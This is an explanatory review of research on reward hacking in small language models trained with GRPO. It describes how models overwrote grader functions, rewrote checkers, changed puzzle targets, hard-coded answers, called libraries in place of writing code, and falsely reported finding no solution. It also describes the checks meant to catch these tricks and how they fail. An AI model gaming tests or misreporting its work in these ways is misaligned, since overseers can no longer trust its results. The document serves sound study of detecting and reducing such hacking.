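# Detecting and reducing reward hacking in small reasoning models with audits and lightweight verifiers

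## How GRPO turns a flawed test into a learned habit

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program compares it with a known solution or runs its code against a set of tests, and the outcome becomes the reward. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely. RLVR has improved language models at mathematics and programming, but it works only as well as the check does. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives an example of a bad check, in which code passes the available tests but fails on inputs those tests omit. Such code earns the same reward as a correct program, so the model learns to write more of it, which is called reward hacking.

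Two forms of reward hacking come up in programming tasks. In test manipulation, the model changes, replaces or bypasses the code that grades it. In library outsourcing, which is less obvious, the model calls an existing library routine to do what the task asked it to implement itself.

Reward hacking harms more than accuracy if the habit spreads. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites two earlier studies of this. In Denison and colleagues (2024), models went from simple hacks to complex ones, and MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that hack can become misaligned more broadly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on hackable coding tasks and then gave it unfamiliar tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. Its hack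 rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%, averaged over repeated training runs, but rose only slightly on two other sets.

### One training step

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the usual algorithm for this kind of training. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. At each step, the model samples K answers to a prompt, called rollouts, and a program scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each score and, in the original version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. This gives each rollout's advantage. The optimizer makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and the updated model generates the rollouts for the next step.

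Wong and colleagues sample K = 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts per step, so each update uses 256 rollouts and a 400-step run uses about 100,000. Most implementations also limit how much a single update can change the model and penalize it for drifting from its starting point, but neither is part of the advantage calculation.

GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt. If all K answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *Steering RL Training*, a blog post that Wong, Engels and Nanda published in December 2025, notes that GRPO therefore has no direct way to credit one part of an answer and blame another. If a program solves its problem correctly but also contains a few lines that disable the grader, it earns the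 full reward, and training reinforces those lines along with the solution.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the division raises advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out.

### Three kinds of check

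The training test is the check whose result becomes the reward. Papers on reward hacking also call it a "weak verifier" or "proxy reward". It runs on every rollout, so it has to be fast. In the LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues, a collection of medium and hard programming problems, the test calls a function named run_tests(). An answer that defines its own run_tests() replaces the real one. Code that compiles and passes earns a reward of 3.5, and code that only compiles earns 0.5.

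The reference check, also called the "strong verifier" or "ground truth", determines whether the answer really does the task. For LeetCode, it runs the problem's real test suite. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and the reference check evaluates that expression against the original numbers, even if the model has changed the files. Researchers can run both checks on every rollout to count hacks while keeping the results out of the reward. It is unusual for a reference check to be this easy to run. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a stronger check exists but takes too many resources to run on everything. They concede that they chose to impose this limit in their own experiments, which use the same two environments.

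A lightweight verifier, or monitor, is a cheap extra check that flags suspected hacks and is sometimes wrong. It can be a code rule that searches the answer for a telltale line, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), or an LLM judge (a second language model that reads the prompt and the answer and gives a score). In the *Steering RL Training* experiments, a run that recorded activations for a probe used five GPUs and took about three and a half hours, compared with four GPUs and three hours for an ordinary run. The judge was billed per call, and Wong reports in *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions* that it accounted for $884 of a total compute bill of $7,909.

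Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, skip the extra checks and detect hacking from the rewards alone. They compare two runs that use the same training test, one in which every accepted answer is correct and another in which some accepted answers are wrong. The test returns the same rewards, the model receives the same updates, and the complete record of answers, scores and gradients has the same distribution, so no monitor restricted to that record can distinguish the runs. The proof allows any accepted answer to be the wrong one, which means it assumes no knowledge of what wrong answers look like. Programmers do have such knowledge, and one who reads an answer that redefines run_tests() recognizes the trick at once. A lightweight verifier can work because its makers build in some of this knowledge, but it will probably work badly on tricks they did not think of.

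### Correct answers, hacks and failures

The training test and the reference check sort rollouts into three classes. A correct answer passes both, a hack passes the training test but fails the reference check, and a failure fails the training test. Li and colleagues define the classes this way because they assume the training test never rejects a correct answer.

Some of these definitions are broader than the word "hack" suggests. Moya and colleagues count every accepted wrong answer, which would include an honest attempt with a bug that an incomplete test suite missed. This is hardly a problem in the LeetCode environment, because training uses the full test suite unless the answer replaces it.

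Even a correct answer can contain an attempt to cheat, so Wong and colleagues also record whether the answer defines its own run_tests(). This gives five categories.

| Category | Defines its own run_tests()? | Training test | Reference check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Pass | Pass |
| Correct; attempted reward hacking | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Reward hacking | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| Attempted reward hacking | Yes | Fail | Not considered |
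| Incorrect | No | Fail | Fail |

An attempted hack, in the broad sense, is any rollout with "yes" in the second column. There can be many more attempted hacks than hacks. *Steering RL Training* reports results for Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, after 200 steps of training on the LeetCode problems in three runs with different random seeds. About 79% of its answers on evaluation problems were hacks. Another 14% were correct but overwrote the test function anyway. A count of hacks alone would miss those answers, although they show the same habit and would be hacks if the problem were too hard for the model to solve.

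The hack rate also depends on the denominator. In a group of 16 rollouts with two correct answers, two hacks and twelve failures, hacks make up 12.5% of all rollouts and 50% of those that pass. Li and colleagues report hacks as a share of all rollouts, while the theory of Moya and colleagues mostly concerns their share of passing rollouts.

### Why a rare hack gets the strongest push

The advantage of a passing answer depends on how many of its siblings pass. Let k of the K answers pass and earn a reward a, and let all the others earn the same lower reward b. A passing answer then lies (a − b)(K − k)/K above the group's mean. The standard deviation, computed with K − 1 in its denominator, is (a − b)√(k(K − k)/(K(K − 1))). When one divides the first by the second, the rewards cancel:

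advantage of a passing answer = √((K − 1)(K − k) / (K·k))

With division by the standard deviation, a larger reward for passing would not change the advantage, which depends only on the number of passes in the group. With the LeetCode rewards and a single pass among 16 answers, the mean is 0.6875, the passing answer lies 2.8125 above it, the standard deviation is 0.75, and the advantage is 3.75. The table gives other cases for K = 16. Its last two columns show the advantage without the division and a measure of how strongly the whole group influences the model.

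| Passing answers (k) | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Pass, without division | Size of the group's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 2.81 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.56 | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.56 | −1.68 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0 | none fail | 0 | 0 |

A hack that is the only passing answer in its group gets almost seven times the advantage of a hack in a group where twelve answers pass. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the ratio is still 3.75 to 1. GRPO therefore reinforces a hack most strongly when it is rare and the model otherwise fails to solve the problem.

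The formula gives a lone correct answer the same 3.75 as a lone hack, and for correct answers this emphasis on rare successes is useful. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares both versions of the algorithm on 6,000 simulated prompts and finds that GRPO raised success on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. But the emphasis that helps a model learn from one correct solution in sixteen attempts also makes it learn from a single successful hack.

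The worked values change slightly if the standard deviation is computed with K in the denominator, as Bay and Yearick do, which raises the advantage of a lone pass to about 3.87. The formula also applies only when all the other answers earn the same reward, but LeetCode code earns 0 if it does not compile and 0.5 if it compiles but fails. Li and colleagues point out that with such answers in the group, the advantage of a pass need not fall steadily as k rises.

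A more important distinction is between one rollout's advantage and its group's total effect on the model. Bay and Yearick show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update on a prompt points from the failing answers toward the passing ones and is scaled by √(k(K − k))/K. This factor, shown in the last column of the table, peaks when the group splits evenly. A lone hack receives a large advantage, but its group moves the model only about half as far as an evenly split group does. As hacks become more common on a prompt, each one gets less reinforcement, but the total pull toward hacking grows until about half the answers pass, then weakens. Once all 16 answers hack successfully, the update is zero, so the reward does nothing to discourage hacking on that prompt.

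A group also contributes nothing to training until at least one answer, correct or not, passes the test. On a problem that a model solves 5% of the time, about 44% of groups of 16 contain no pass (0.95 to the sixteenth power).

### From one hack to a habit

Moya and colleagues use a simplified model of training over many steps, in which training follows the exact gradient of the reward, without sampling noise. The reward depends only on the share of answers that pass, not on whether those answers are correct or hacks, so it can rise while correctness falls. For example, if passes rise from 30% to 50% of all answers while hacks rise from 10% to 60% of passes, correct answers fall from 27% to 20% of all answers.

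In their analysis, two forces determine whether hacks become more common relative to correct answers. The first is hack bias. Existing hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the passing answers, so, other things equal, a larger share produces a stronger push toward hacking. The second is leakage, in which an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour hacks even more, perhaps because the model represents hacks and correct answers similarly. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh the bias, the share of hacks shrinks, so a flawed test can make hacking self-reinforcing but does not always do so.

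GRPO can also only reinforce a hack that the model sometimes tries, because a large advantage has no effect on answers the model never produces. *Steering RL Training* reports that Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers before training. At 256 rollouts per step, that is roughly one attempt every four steps, which was evidently enough, since the model was exploiting the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. But when Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models trained with various set-ups learned hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

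### Why researchers use small models

The models in this research have roughly 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. Li and colleagues train two models, with three and four billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b is near the top of the range. The obvious reason to use models this small is that they are cheaper to train. One training run by Wong and colleagues takes 8 to 12 hours on a single H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, because they train a small set of added weights and leave the original model fixed.

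Small models are cheap enough to train repeatedly, and these experiments badly need repetition. In *Steering RL Training*, most attempts to prevent hacking ended with either almost no hacking or a rise to 40–60% of answers. Runs with the same settings could end either way, so a single run is weak evidence. Wong and colleagues later ran every configuration with ten seeds, which few groups could afford with a large model.

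The weights also have to be open, because a probe needs the model's activations. Altering the reward or dropping a rollout from the update requires control of the training code. Khalifa and colleagues add that the true reward in the environments used for the most advanced models is expensive, depends on judgement and is kept on private infrastructure, so outsiders cannot trace a hack to the training decision that caused it.

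This setup differs somewhat from the systems people use. Qwen3-4B can reason at length before it answers, but Wong and colleagues turn that off during training. They also warn that larger models may hack in more sophisticated ways, and that probes for such models may be harder to train.

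## How small models learn to manipulate tests

A model can learn to manipulate a test only if its training environment gives it a way to do so. Researchers have published several open environments with this flaw, most of them built on programming problems, and have trained small models in them with no monitor or penalty. The results range from no hacking to hacking in nearly every answer, and the same model can end up near either extreme depending on the environment.

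### Overwriting the grader on LeetCode

In the LeetCode environment, an answer can replace the grader's run_tests() function with its own. A programmer could easily leave this loophole by mistake. The model is told at the end of the prompt that run_tests() will be used to evaluate its solution, but not that it can redefine the function.

*Steering RL Training* notes that in some earlier experiments, researchers asked models to hack or gave them incorrect unit tests. A model that alters an incorrect test may only be trying to reconcile contradictory instructions. On LeetCode, a correct solution always earns the full reward, so the model never has to cheat to comply.

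Wong and colleagues left out the problems that Qwen3-4B already solved every time. They trained on 992 of the remaining 1,230 and kept the other 238 for testing. Qwen3-4B's average score on these problems was about 20% before training, so it had plenty of room to improve without manipulating the tests.

Qwen3-4B had its thinking mode off in the first three runs. Within 200 steps, it went from almost never hacking to hacking in about 79% of its answers to the evaluation problems. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked in about 0% of their answers. The evaluation prompts also used other names for the function, such as verify_answer, so the models had learned to replace whichever function the prompt named.

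Some replacement functions returned at once without testing anything. Others checked a few hard-coded answers, ran only the examples from the problem statement, or printed values without comparing them. A few contained wrong test cases that matched the model's wrong solution. In some runs, correct answers that also overwrote the function became rarer near the end, while outright hacks became more common. This fits how GRPO works, because once the model replaces the grader, correct and incorrect solutions earn the same reward and training no longer favours the correct ones.

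Wong and colleagues later ran the environment with ten seeds for 400 steps. They count a run as hacking when hacks outnumber correct answers during training, and all ten unmonitored runs met this criterion.

The timing of hacking is much less regular than the outcome. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with two loopholes. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts are hacks. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts per prompt moved the onset considerably, even with the same starting model. The onset also varied between runs with identical settings. For each of eight sets of settings, they compared the median onset of five runs with that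 of five others, and the two medians differed by about 24% on average.

More rollouts per prompt made hacking start sooner. One possible reason is GRPO's advantage formula, which gives a lone passing answer an advantage of 3.75 in a group of 16 but about 7.9 in a group of 64, the largest size Deng and colleagues used. A rare hack therefore gets stronger reinforcement in a larger group if all the other answers fail.

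### Two models that stopped and started again

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Microsoft's four-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems with a run_tests() function that the models could rewrite. They chose models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became routine in post-training, so that any hacking could not be left over from earlier training of that kind. They used the same rewards as in the Qwen3-4B experiments, and each run lasted 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step.

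Both models went through three phases, in all five seeds:

- During roughly the first 10 steps, many answers rewrote the test function but failed anyway, because the model's solution did not pass the model's own tests.
- From about step 10 to step 25, rewriting became less common and the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded.
- After about step 25, rewriting returned in a form that always worked. The new test functions printed a success message and checked nothing.

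Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but their example looks more like a habit of adding tests to code. At step 5, Phi-4-mini answered a problem about whether two strings are exactly one edit apart, and added some tests. One asserted that "abc" and "abdc" are not one edit apart, although inserting a "d" turns the first into the second. A model trying to cheat would have little reason to write a demanding test and get it wrong. GRPO would discourage the habit while the added tests lowered reward, then reinforce it strongly once some of them could not fail. Wu and Tang suggest instead that the honest attempts in the middle phase taught the models what a passable output looks like, but they do not test this.

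After training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its answers to test problems and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. Both were also worse at programming than their counterparts trained without the loophole. When Wu and Tang closed the loophole for evaluation, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% for its counterpart, and Llama-3.2-3B solved 1.9%, compared with 6.8%. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, Phi-4-mini scored 57.3% and its counterpart 68.2%. Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in the same environment, and these hacked in 79.0% and 75.2% of their answers.

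To find out why hacking returned, the researchers changed how much reward the models could earn honestly. When they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. They then kept the problems the same and limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. Lower limits shortened the honest phase and made hacking take over sooner in both models. This is good evidence that a shortage of honest reward speeds up hacking, because the limit changes neither the loophole nor the difficulty of the problems.

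### Changing the puzzle or the checker in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues designed Countdown-Code so that they could measure hacking exactly and cheaply. The model receives two short files. One, solution.py, contains some numbers, a target and a blank space for an arithmetic expression. The other, test.py, contains a function that checks whether the expression uses each number once and equals the target. The model returns edited versions of both files and can change anything in either. Two quantities then describe its answer:

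R_proxy = 1 if the test in the returned files gives True without an error, and 0 otherwise

R_true = 1 if the expression equals the original target and uses each original number exactly once, and 0 otherwise

An answer is a hack when R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0. The training reward combines R_proxy with a reward for correct formatting and does not include R_true.

A model can cheat by rewriting the checker, test.py, so that it always returns True, or by changing the numbers or the target in solution.py to make the puzzle easier. Khalifa and colleagues show both exploits on the same puzzle, which asks for 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tried a few sums, arrived at 175, and changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after the fine-tuning described below, claimed that an exhaustive search had found no solution, although 83 − 96/6 − 10 = 57. It left the expression empty and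 replaced the checker.

The Countdown-Code prompt invites hacking more than the LeetCode prompt does. It includes the whole test, requests both files back and states that the model will earn a reward only if the test passes. Even so, only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the puzzles. Both hacking models began to hack as R_true stopped improving, and by the end of training about 60% of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers contained hacks. Each run made five passes through the training problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. Khalifa and colleagues do not report the number of seeds, so each result may come from a single run.

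### A few hacks in the fine-tuning data

Developers often train a small model on worked answers from a stronger one, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before using reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers to Countdown-Code puzzles from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes cheated without being asked to. As is common practice, they kept only the answers that passed the test. Of these 15,599 answers, fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) were hacks.

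After fine-tuning on this data, all the models still started reinforcement learning with hack rates near zero. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had hacked under reinforcement learning alone, began to exploit the test within 100 steps, and their hack rates peaked at 80–90% during training. In the final evaluation, 96.3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers were hacks when it always chose the most probable next token, and 85.0% were hacks when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. The hacks in the fine-tuning data caused this increase, since hacking stayed near zero when Khalifa and colleagues filtered them out and repeated the training. With the hacks left in, Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked at all, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

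The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also have learned a particular method from the examples. Nearly all of its hacks rewrote the checker, as o4-mini had done, while every hack by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, changed the target. The comparison covers only one model of each kind, and the two also differ in size.

To measure the effect of contamination more carefully, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. More contamination generally meant earlier hacking. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a hacking rate near 80% at all three contamination levels, but got there at different speeds. With 5% contamination, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached about 45–52%.

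Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks matters, and they contrast this with earlier work on data poisoning, in which a fixed number of bad examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of proportion from that of number, because raising the proportion from 5% to 20% in a set of 2,000 examples also raises the number of hacks from 100 to 400. One result weakly favours proportion: Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after seeing 100 hacks among 2,000 examples than after seeing nearly 200 among 15,599. But the larger set also contained many more honest solutions, and learning from those could alone have made the model rely less on hacks.

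Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gives another reason to think that honest examples matter. It reached about 60% without fine-tuning, which is higher than its rate after fine-tuning on any of the three contaminated sets. A dataset with a few hacks may therefore both show the model an exploit and make it better at the real task. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model.

### Hacking on unfamiliar problems

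Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the fine-tuned and reinforced models problems from HumanEval. The models could see up to three test cases for each problem, and the rest were hidden. GPT-5 nano, the LLM judge, flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer designed to pass them. The hack rate is the share of flagged solutions among those that passed the visible tests.

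This rate rose from 0.03 in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 0.38 after reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code, and from 0.04 to 0.41 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen3-8B was still at 0.03 after fine-tuning and reached 0.17 after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of its increase came in the second stage. On LeetCode problems, the three models ended lower, between 0.10 and 0.14.

Few of these numbers are exact, because they depend on the judge's decisions. The judge's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) between 0.60 and 0.81. But some answers were almost certainly attempts to manipulate the test. When asked for a number's largest divisor smaller than itself, one model wrote code that returned 1 for every input and added a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass.

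The models had practised rewriting a checker, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit tests rather than a single trick. That is plausible, but the HumanEval prompt closely follows the Countdown-Code prompt. Each presents two files, asks the model to return both and ties the reward to passing the test. The prompt alone cannot explain the rise in hacking, since the original models hardly ever hacked when given the same one. Still, the results do not show how far the tendency would extend to tasks that look different.

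### Models that were slow to learn

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had much more trouble getting models to hack. Its testbed, djinn, contains about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker serves as the reference. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a certain string as a comment, while others are hard even for strong open models. In one of the hard exploits, the checker computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it gives to the submitted code, so the code can change the inputs to a case with a known answer. Every problem description contains a clue to its exploit, disguised as a specification, log or error message.

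EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the models were slow to hack unprompted. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' rewards grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward itself. This gap overstates the hacking, because some flawed checkers also passed honest attempts that had bugs.

The group then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally capable, each finding about 35% of them. They differed much more in how often they hacked without being asked. GPT-OSS 20B exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5%.

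An experiment at the UK AI Security Institute suggests that GPT-OSS models are not simply more prone to hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters and Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The environment allowed three exploits. The code could return an object that compares as equal to everything, exit with a success signal before the tests ran, or alter the test report.

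In one version, the prompt described these exploits and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway, at most settings of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In another, the prompt gave no clues, but the researchers had first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, that described the exploits. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, in two seeds each, while neither GPT-OSS model did. The comparison is not quite fair, because the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's post-training and the Olmo models had not been post-trained. Learning about the exploits from the documents did little to increase hacking until reinforcement learning began to reward it.

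### What susceptibility depends on

Three models appear in both the LeetCode and Countdown-Code experiments, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives hacks as a share of all answers.

| Model | LeetCode, reinforcement learning alone | Countdown-Code, reinforcement learning alone | Countdown-Code, after SFT with 1.2% hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79% | Did not learn to hack | Below 20% |
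| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | Did not learn to hack | Below 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | Did not learn to hack | 80–90% at its peak |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Not tested | Did not learn to hack | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not tested | Did not learn to hack | Near zero |

All three shared models hacked in at least three quarters of their answers on LeetCode, but none learned to hack on Countdown-Code without examples, so a model's susceptibility is not fixed. Model family still matters within a single environment. In the last two rows, the same data and procedure produced almost constant hacking in Qwen2.5-7B and almost none in Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody has established why, though Khalifa and colleagues suspect differences in pre-training or post-training.

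The difficulty of the honest task probably explains much of the difference between the environments. Qwen3-4B began with a score of about 20% on the LeetCode problems. Honest reward is easier to earn on Countdown-Code, where Qwen2.5-7B reached about 78% after fine-tuning on data that didn't teach it to hack. Other experiments support this explanation. All of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs came to hack on the standard LeetCode problems, but only 60% did on an easier set. Golechha and colleagues saw more consistent hacking when they switched to harder problems. Wu and Tang provide the strongest evidence, because their limit on correct answers reduced honest reward and changed nothing else.

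Prior examples of an exploit matter most when a model would otherwise be unlikely to find it. Qwen3-8B needed them on Countdown-Code but not on LeetCode. A few examples can be enough, even if no hacking is visible before reinforcement learning starts, which makes the problem easy to miss.

Hacking also seems to depend on how hard the exploit is to find and reuse. On LeetCode, the same few lines work on every problem, so the model can reuse what it learns from one hack on the next prompt. In djinn, an exploit learned on one problem may be useless on another, which could help explain why hacking grew so slowly there. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested existing models, without further training, on the word game Wordle while a file containing the solution was on the computer. The average hack rate fell with each step that made the file harder to find,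 from lying in the open to being encrypted and buried among many folders. Two of the five models always cheated at the easiest level and never at any other.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. Among the fine-tuned Countdown-Code models, the highest hacking rates came from models with seven or eight billion parameters. But Khalifa and colleagues updated all the weights of the three- and four-billion-parameter models and trained only a small set of added weights in the larger ones, so size and training method changed together. On LeetCode, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B hacked at nearly the same rate.

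Training settings may also account for part of the gap between environments. The LeetCode runs used 16 rollouts per prompt and a learning rate of 0.00007, compared with 8 rollouts and 0.000003 for the Countdown-Code runs. Deng and colleagues found that both settings affect when hacking starts, so some of the Countdown-Code models that never hacked might have done so with more rollouts or a higher learning rate. The low learning rate cannot fully explain the gap, because Qwen3-8B learned to hack within 100 steps at that learning rate once it had seen examples.

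## Library outsourcing and the checks that catch it

Rewriting the grader is cheating on any programming task, but whether calling a library is cheating depends on the specification. If a user wants a Python program that multiplies two matrices, the sensible answer is one call to NumPy, the usual library for numerical work. The same call counts as library outsourcing if the task is to write the multiplication routine, because the model has skipped the task. The prompt must say that the model has to write the routine itself, since a model that uses NumPy when nothing forbids it has followed its instructions.

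### Why output tests miss it

An output test runs the answer on some inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Outsourced code passes because the library's results are correct. Adding inputs does not help, and neither does protecting the tests, since the model does not change them. The reference check used for LeetCode, which runs the full test suite, would also count an outsourced answer as correct. A reference check can catch outsourcing only if it also examines how the program got its result.

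Many of these tasks also reward speed. Specialists have tuned the routines in NumPy and PyTorch (the main library for neural networks) for years, so code that calls these routines usually runs faster than anything a small model can write. The hack can therefore earn more reward than a correct solution, whereas on LeetCode the two earn the same.

### Unsloth's matrix-multiplication example

*RL Reward Hacking*, a guide from the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, describes training gpt-oss-20b with GRPO to write fast matrix multiplication. The model called NumPy, PyTorch and other libraries, reused stored results, and edited the timing function to report zero elapsed time.

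To stop the outsourcing, Unsloth checks the generated code for imports from outside Python's standard library. This takes little compute, but a search for import statements would miss code that loads NumPy by passing its name as text to Python's import function. The standard library itself has, since version 3.12, included a function that computes the dot product of two lists, which is most of the work in multiplying matrices. The specification has to include a rule on whether that function is allowed.

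The model avoided computation by caching its output and by searching Python's global variables for the right answer. To counter this, Unsloth wipes the cache with a large fake matrix and times the code over several loops. The matrix would clear the processor's cache, but probably not a Python dictionary of earlier answers. Using new inputs on every run would make such a dictionary useless.

Unsloth protects the timer by restricting the names that the generated function can access. Python looks up any name that a function has not defined in a dictionary of global variables. Unsloth runs the generated code so that its definitions go into an empty dictionary, then rebuilds the function with another empty dictionary as its globals. The function can no longer reach the timer, stored results or a copy of NumPy that the training script loaded earlier. In current versions of Python it can still import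 a library inside its own body, so the import check remains necessary. The restriction also breaks legitimate programs that put part of their work in a separate helper function, because the main function cannot find the helper and crashes.

Unsloth reports that the model then wrote genuinely optimized routines. But the guide gives no hack rates, so it is more useful as a list of tricks than as evidence of how well the countermeasures work.

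### Why copying pays in GPU-kernel training

Much of the research on outsourcing concerns GPU kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics processor. The model receives a PyTorch reference program and must replace its operations with kernels it writes in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, or in Triton, a simpler language based on Python. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 250 such problems: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (Level 3). The reward usually depends on whether the new program's output matches the reference program's and how much faster it runs.

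The easiest way for a model to give a correct answer is to copy the reference program. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) often saw a seven-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, do this in early experiments. Their reward can favor copying. An incorrect program gets 0, and a correct one gets 0.3 plus its speedup, which is the reference program's running time divided by its own. A copy runs at the reference speed and gets 1.3, while a kernel the model writes itself gets only 0.8 if it takes twice as long.

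In a group of 16 answers with one copy, one honest kernel of that kind and 14 failures, GRPO gives the copy an advantage of about 3.2 and the honest kernel about 1.8. If the honest kernel also fails, the copy is the only answer that passes, and its advantage rises to 3.75. Baronio and colleagues also attribute the hacking they saw to this effect.

They switched to QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and is not a small model by the standards of this field. It hacked too. On Level 2 problems it wrote kernels for cheap operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the expensive convolutions to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded with text rules that give zero reward to any answer containing one of the following:

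- `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`, the parts of PyTorch that hold its neural-network operations.
- `try` or `except`. The model had wrapped a broken kernel in a try block that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed.
- `pass`, Python's empty statement. The model had defined its answer as an empty subclass of the reference program, which inherits all the working code.

These rules are quick to run but can reject legitimate code. Taken literally, the `torch.nn` rule would reject a kernel that Baronio and colleagues present as a success, because the kernel stores its weights with `torch.nn.Parameter`. Their prompt allows `torch.nn.Parameter`, so the actual check presumably does too. A plain search for `pass` would also reject a legitimate program with a comment that mentions a second pass over the data.

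### Six hacks found while training GPT-5

In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5, a frontier model, to write Triton kernels. They had also tried Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, but the reward soon stopped rising. They sorted the hacks they observed into six types, all of which give correct output.

The table shows which of three checks would catch each hack. The first searches the code for a reference to the program's custom kernel. The second runs the program and records whether the kernel starts. The third replaces the kernel's result with random numbers and tests whether the final answer changes. Tehrani and colleagues used only the first, followed by an LLM judge. The entries in the other two columns follow from how their examples work.

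| Hack | What the program does | Code refers to kernel? | Kernel runs? | Answer depends on kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the ordinary PyTorch operation | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Unused output | Runs the kernel and discards its result | Missed | Missed | Caught |
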